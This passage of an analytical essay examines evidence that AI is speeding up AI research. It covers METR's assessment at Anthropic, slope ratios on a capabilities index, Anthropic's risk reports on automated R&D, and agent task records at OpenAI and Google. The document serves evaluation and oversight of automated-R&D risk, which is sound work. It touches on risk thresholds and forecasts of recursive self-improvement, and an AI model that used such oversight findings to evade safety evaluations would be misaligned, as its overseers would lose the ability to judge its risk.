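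The evidence that judged work is improving more slowly is much weaker. The CRUX result comes from a single round, so it can't show a trend, though Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluation regularly. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three metrics, mostly in programming and maths, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify. That warning is a reason to look for a difference in rates, not a measurement of one. Epoch AI saw no such acceleration on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, where models work without external tools, but it had little earlier data to compare with.

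The Remote Labor Index suggests the opposite, at least for projects with a clear brief. Todd accepts that progress may be slower than average on work where the agent has to choose the goal or the measure of success, and names research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing as possible cases. If that is right, the delay on those tasks is growing even though the models are improving. METR's evaluation-design task is the closest existing test, and its grades have risen within a year from clearly below the bar to borderline above it. To compare that rate with a doubling time of 3.6 months, METR would need to repeat the task with several generations of models, have the same staff grade old and new designs without knowing which model wrote them, and grade designs by people on the same scale.

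## What records from AI companies add to benchmark scores

AI companies have evidence that outside evaluators can't collect, such as the scores of unreleased models and logs of the tasks that staff give to agents. Some of this evidence became public in late 2026. METR concluded from Anthropic's data that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but data from OpenAI and Google suggested that agents doing real work reliably finish only short tasks.

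### METR at Anthropic

The conclusion about Anthropic comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that they did not test the unreleased models.

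Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI fixes the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An analyst can measure how the pace of progress changed by plotting each model's score against its date, fitting one straight line to the models before October 2025 and another to the later ones, and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. For a model that Anthropic never released, METR could use the date when most Anthropic employees got access to it.

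METR's main estimate of this ratio is 1.9. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and gives the recent slope as 29 points per year. The earlier slope would then be about 15 points per year, so Anthropic recently made roughly as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two.

### From scores to capability

The ratio of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scores on such an index are noisy enough to explain most of that width. For the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Epoch AI gives an interval of 129.9 to 138.7, or about 4.4 points either way. If two models a year apart had independent errors of this size, a slope of 29 points per year would be uncertain by about 6 points. That alone would give the ratio a range of 1.5 to 2.3.

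The interval covers only errors in the models' scores. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across tasks, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well, according to Brinsa. Lewis raised this problem about equal steps on a scale. If a point above the October 2025 level represents only 60% as much capability as a point below it, the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.1, even though the models' benchmark results stay the same.

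The ratio also depends on the choice of models, and is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. If Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, 1.9 is probably too high.

A sudden jump can also look like a steeper slope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that data from the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with the same pace before and after. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. But dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matches the data quite well. The difference matters for forecasts because a jump from moving to a larger type of model might not happen again.

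Even if the slope did double, AI assistance might not be the cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's running page of short posts, notes that OpenAI's slope on the public index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited that change to coding agents, which were not good enough at the time. Anthropic's slope did not double until late 2025, perhaps because the company got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. This explanation fits the lower ratio for all developers fairly well, since the industry had already sped up before October 2025.

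METR also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes recent scores harder to interpret. Its conclusion doesn't rest on the index alone, but most of the other evidence is secret.

### From well-specified tasks to research as a whole

METR limits its estimate to well-specified tasks and considers the link to broader real-world capability uncertain. An Associated Press report carried by Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), omits this limit from its opening, which says that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

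Extending the estimate to research as a whole requires assuming either that choosing problems and interpreting results have improved as quickly as the work in the benchmarks, or that people can do those parts fast enough to keep up. The interviews partly support the second assumption. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. That helps a lot if implementation was the bottleneck, but much less if the extra experiments have to wait for computing power or if people had skipped those ideas because they were unpromising.

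In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. This caution was justified because the developers in METR's 2025 experiment had wrongly believed that AI tools made them faster. METR's later experiment with a fixed script measured a speed-up directly, but only on one task.

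METR also reports that AI working fully autonomously can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". So at Anthropic in October 2026, AI was mostly speeding up people's research rather than replacing it.

### From faster research to the pace of progress

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from these estimates that AI has made the pace 1.7 times as fast (roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). Partly on this basis, they brought their forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher forward to 2027.

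In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) gives a three-part argument that works backwards from a doubled pace to the researchers' speed-up. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Capability grows through better algorithms and more training compute. Let m be the yearly growth from algorithms and c the yearly growth from compute, both measured in logarithms, so total growth is m + c. If the total doubles while c stays the same, algorithmic growth has to rise from m to 2m + c, a factor of 2 + c/m. This factor is 2.5 if compute contributed half as much growth as algorithms, and 3 if it contributed the same amount. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

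Finding better algorithms takes labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that discoveries are proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). Under this assumption, making 2 to 3 times as many discoveries without extra compute takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Ideas also get harder to find, and faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner. Cotra therefore estimates that the speed-up needed today is about 10, though she is very uncertain. She notes that this is surprisingly close to the staff's answer of 12.

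The agreement is limited evidence because squaring magnifies any error in the starting figure. If we use the 1.4 figure for all developers and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, the pace due to AI is 1.32. The same calculation then gives a labour speed-up of only 2.2 to 2.7 before allowing for harder ideas. The exponent of two also depends on how easily labour can replace compute. If experiments were a strict bottleneck, even a hundredfold speed-up in labour would not double the pace.

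### What the redactions hide

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It told METR it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing evidence includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which bear on the weakest parts of the inference. Readers can argue about the slope of the index, but they can't check why METR thinks AI caused most of the change or why it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) singles out the bottleneck finding.

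Secret evidence may be strong. METR had sole control of its conclusions and disclosed where redactions mattered. But METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not settle the question.

One difference between the public and private versions did become known. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97. No available method can tell 1.97 from 2, so METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

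### The February risk report

METR had already seen in May how hard it is to build a safety case on a company's internal evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any domain. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence: internal suites of AI research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of staff who used the model.

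METR found this survey evidence inadequate. The survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options and poorly framed questions, and earlier METR research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic's summary also counted one missing response as negative. In such a small survey, a single different answer could change the overall result.

METR also objected to the argument itself, because Anthropic had looked mainly at whether a model could fully automate research. A model that only makes researchers much faster could also contribute to the risk, and by November METR was describing this speedup at Anthropic.

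METR agreed with the report's conclusion because of later evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key domain. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

A record of real work can avoid some of these problems, because it counts what agents finished rather than what people believe. OpenAI published two reports titled *Research acceleration* in 2026. The first, in September, announced that the company had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The second, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November), measured agent use, code and experiments across the company.

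The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that take researchers two to four hours. This is more modest than the September announcement might suggest, but the two are consistent, because a system that can do some multi-day tasks may still fail at many three-hour tasks.

Success also varied by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). A programmer can usually test whether inference code is correct and time how fast it runs. So having a good way to test the result doesn't by itself predict success here, although the coding tasks may just have been longer.

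Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a slightly earlier safety report from October, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but reports that some components are becoming automated while people remain involved. Google may be behind Anthropic, or the companies may be measuring different things, since acceleration in benchmark scores is not the same as acceleration of the whole research process.

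### Naam's comparison

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares these internal figures with the time horizons that benchmarks imply. He converts a model's score on the Epoch index into a METR-style horizon at 80% success, then divides it by the company's own figure. For matching models, the benchmark horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

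Naam also gives larger ratios, 133 and 177, based on a leading-edge horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September. Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The larger ratios seem to compare each company's agents with the best model anywhere, so 33 and 41 are the fairer figures. If the internal horizons are the same in both comparisons, the benchmark horizons behind 33 and 41 are between six and seven hours.

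The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of 80% success. In METR's formula with a slope of 1, an agent with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes would finish 21% of three-hour tasks, but OpenAI's agents finished 46% of tasks of about that length. If the two figures describe the same agents, success falls unusually slowly as tasks get longer, with a slope of about 0.57. The 50% horizon would then be about 2.3 hours, against 26 hours for the benchmark, and the ratio would drop from 33 to about 12, which is still large.

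A slope this shallow means that agents fail at many short tasks. Some of those failures may have nothing to do with length, for instance because a request was impossible or the agent lacked access to a file. Such failures hardly affect the 50% horizon but can destroy the 80% one. Take an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours on feasible tasks, again with a slope of 1:

| Share of tasks that fail whatever their length | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
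|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| 10% | 3.2 hours | 30 minutes |
| 15% | 2.8 hours | 15 minutes |
| 20% | 2.4 hours | none |

METR tries to remove impossible tasks from its suite, whereas real work includes many of them. Critics have raised this objection with Naam, who replies in an addendum. If an agent fails a task because it couldn't find a file, the employer still doesn't get the work done, so a measure of usefulness should count such failures, but a measure of how hard a problem the model can solve should not.

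The two sets of human times also assume different amounts of context. METR's times are for a capable newcomer, while OpenAI's are for what its researchers would need on their own projects. In an extreme case from the small test by Kwa and colleagues, an outside contractor needed at least 18 times as long as the maintainers to handle one issue. If context accounted for even a factor of four, the ratio of 12 at 50% success would shrink to 3.

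Differences in how tasks are specified and how success is judged probably explain some of the rest. A benchmark task states everything the agent needs, while a researcher may type one sentence and expect the agent to know which experiment it refers to. Colleagues may also reject output that passes a checker, as the maintainers in METR's study often did.

Naam is therefore right that a benchmark horizon shouldn't be read as the length of task an agent can reliably take over at work. The figures 33 and 41 are poor estimates of how much benchmarks overstate ability, because they combine differences in context, specification and grading with an index conversion that has its own errors.

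Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. This may be the more important result, because a constant difference between the two sets of tasks would not affect the growth rate, and slower growth would lengthen the delay on real work over time. Slower growth would also fit Kinniment and colleagues' finding that models remain weaker on tasks that depend on judgment. But the result holds only if researchers kept delegating the same kinds of work.

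### What people choose to delegate

They probably did not. OpenAI reported in September that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks. Suppose agents succeeded at 79% of training-run checks and 25% of complex inference coding tasks. If three quarters of the delegated tasks were checks and the rest were inference coding, overall success would be 66%. If researchers came to trust the agents more and raised the share of inference coding to half, overall success would fall to 52% even though the agents had not changed. Such a shift could also hide a real improvement.

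People's choice of which tasks to delegate can also make agents look better than they are. They tend not to delegate work they expect an agent to fail at, or work that takes longer to explain than to do. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. If nobody asks an agent to choose a research direction, the log contains no failures at choosing one. Naam's criticism of benchmarks is that they favour well-defined tasks because a machine has to grade them, but delegation favours such tasks too.

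Unlike benchmark scores, usage records can show which work people trust agents with, how often a colleague accepts the result, and how much success depends on files, permissions and unstated aims that a benchmark supplies or leaves out. To estimate how well agents do across research as a whole, a company could randomly sample the tasks its researchers planned for a given month, including those they would have kept for themselves. Agents would attempt every sampled task with the access a new colleague would get, and researchers would grade the results without knowing which came from an agent.
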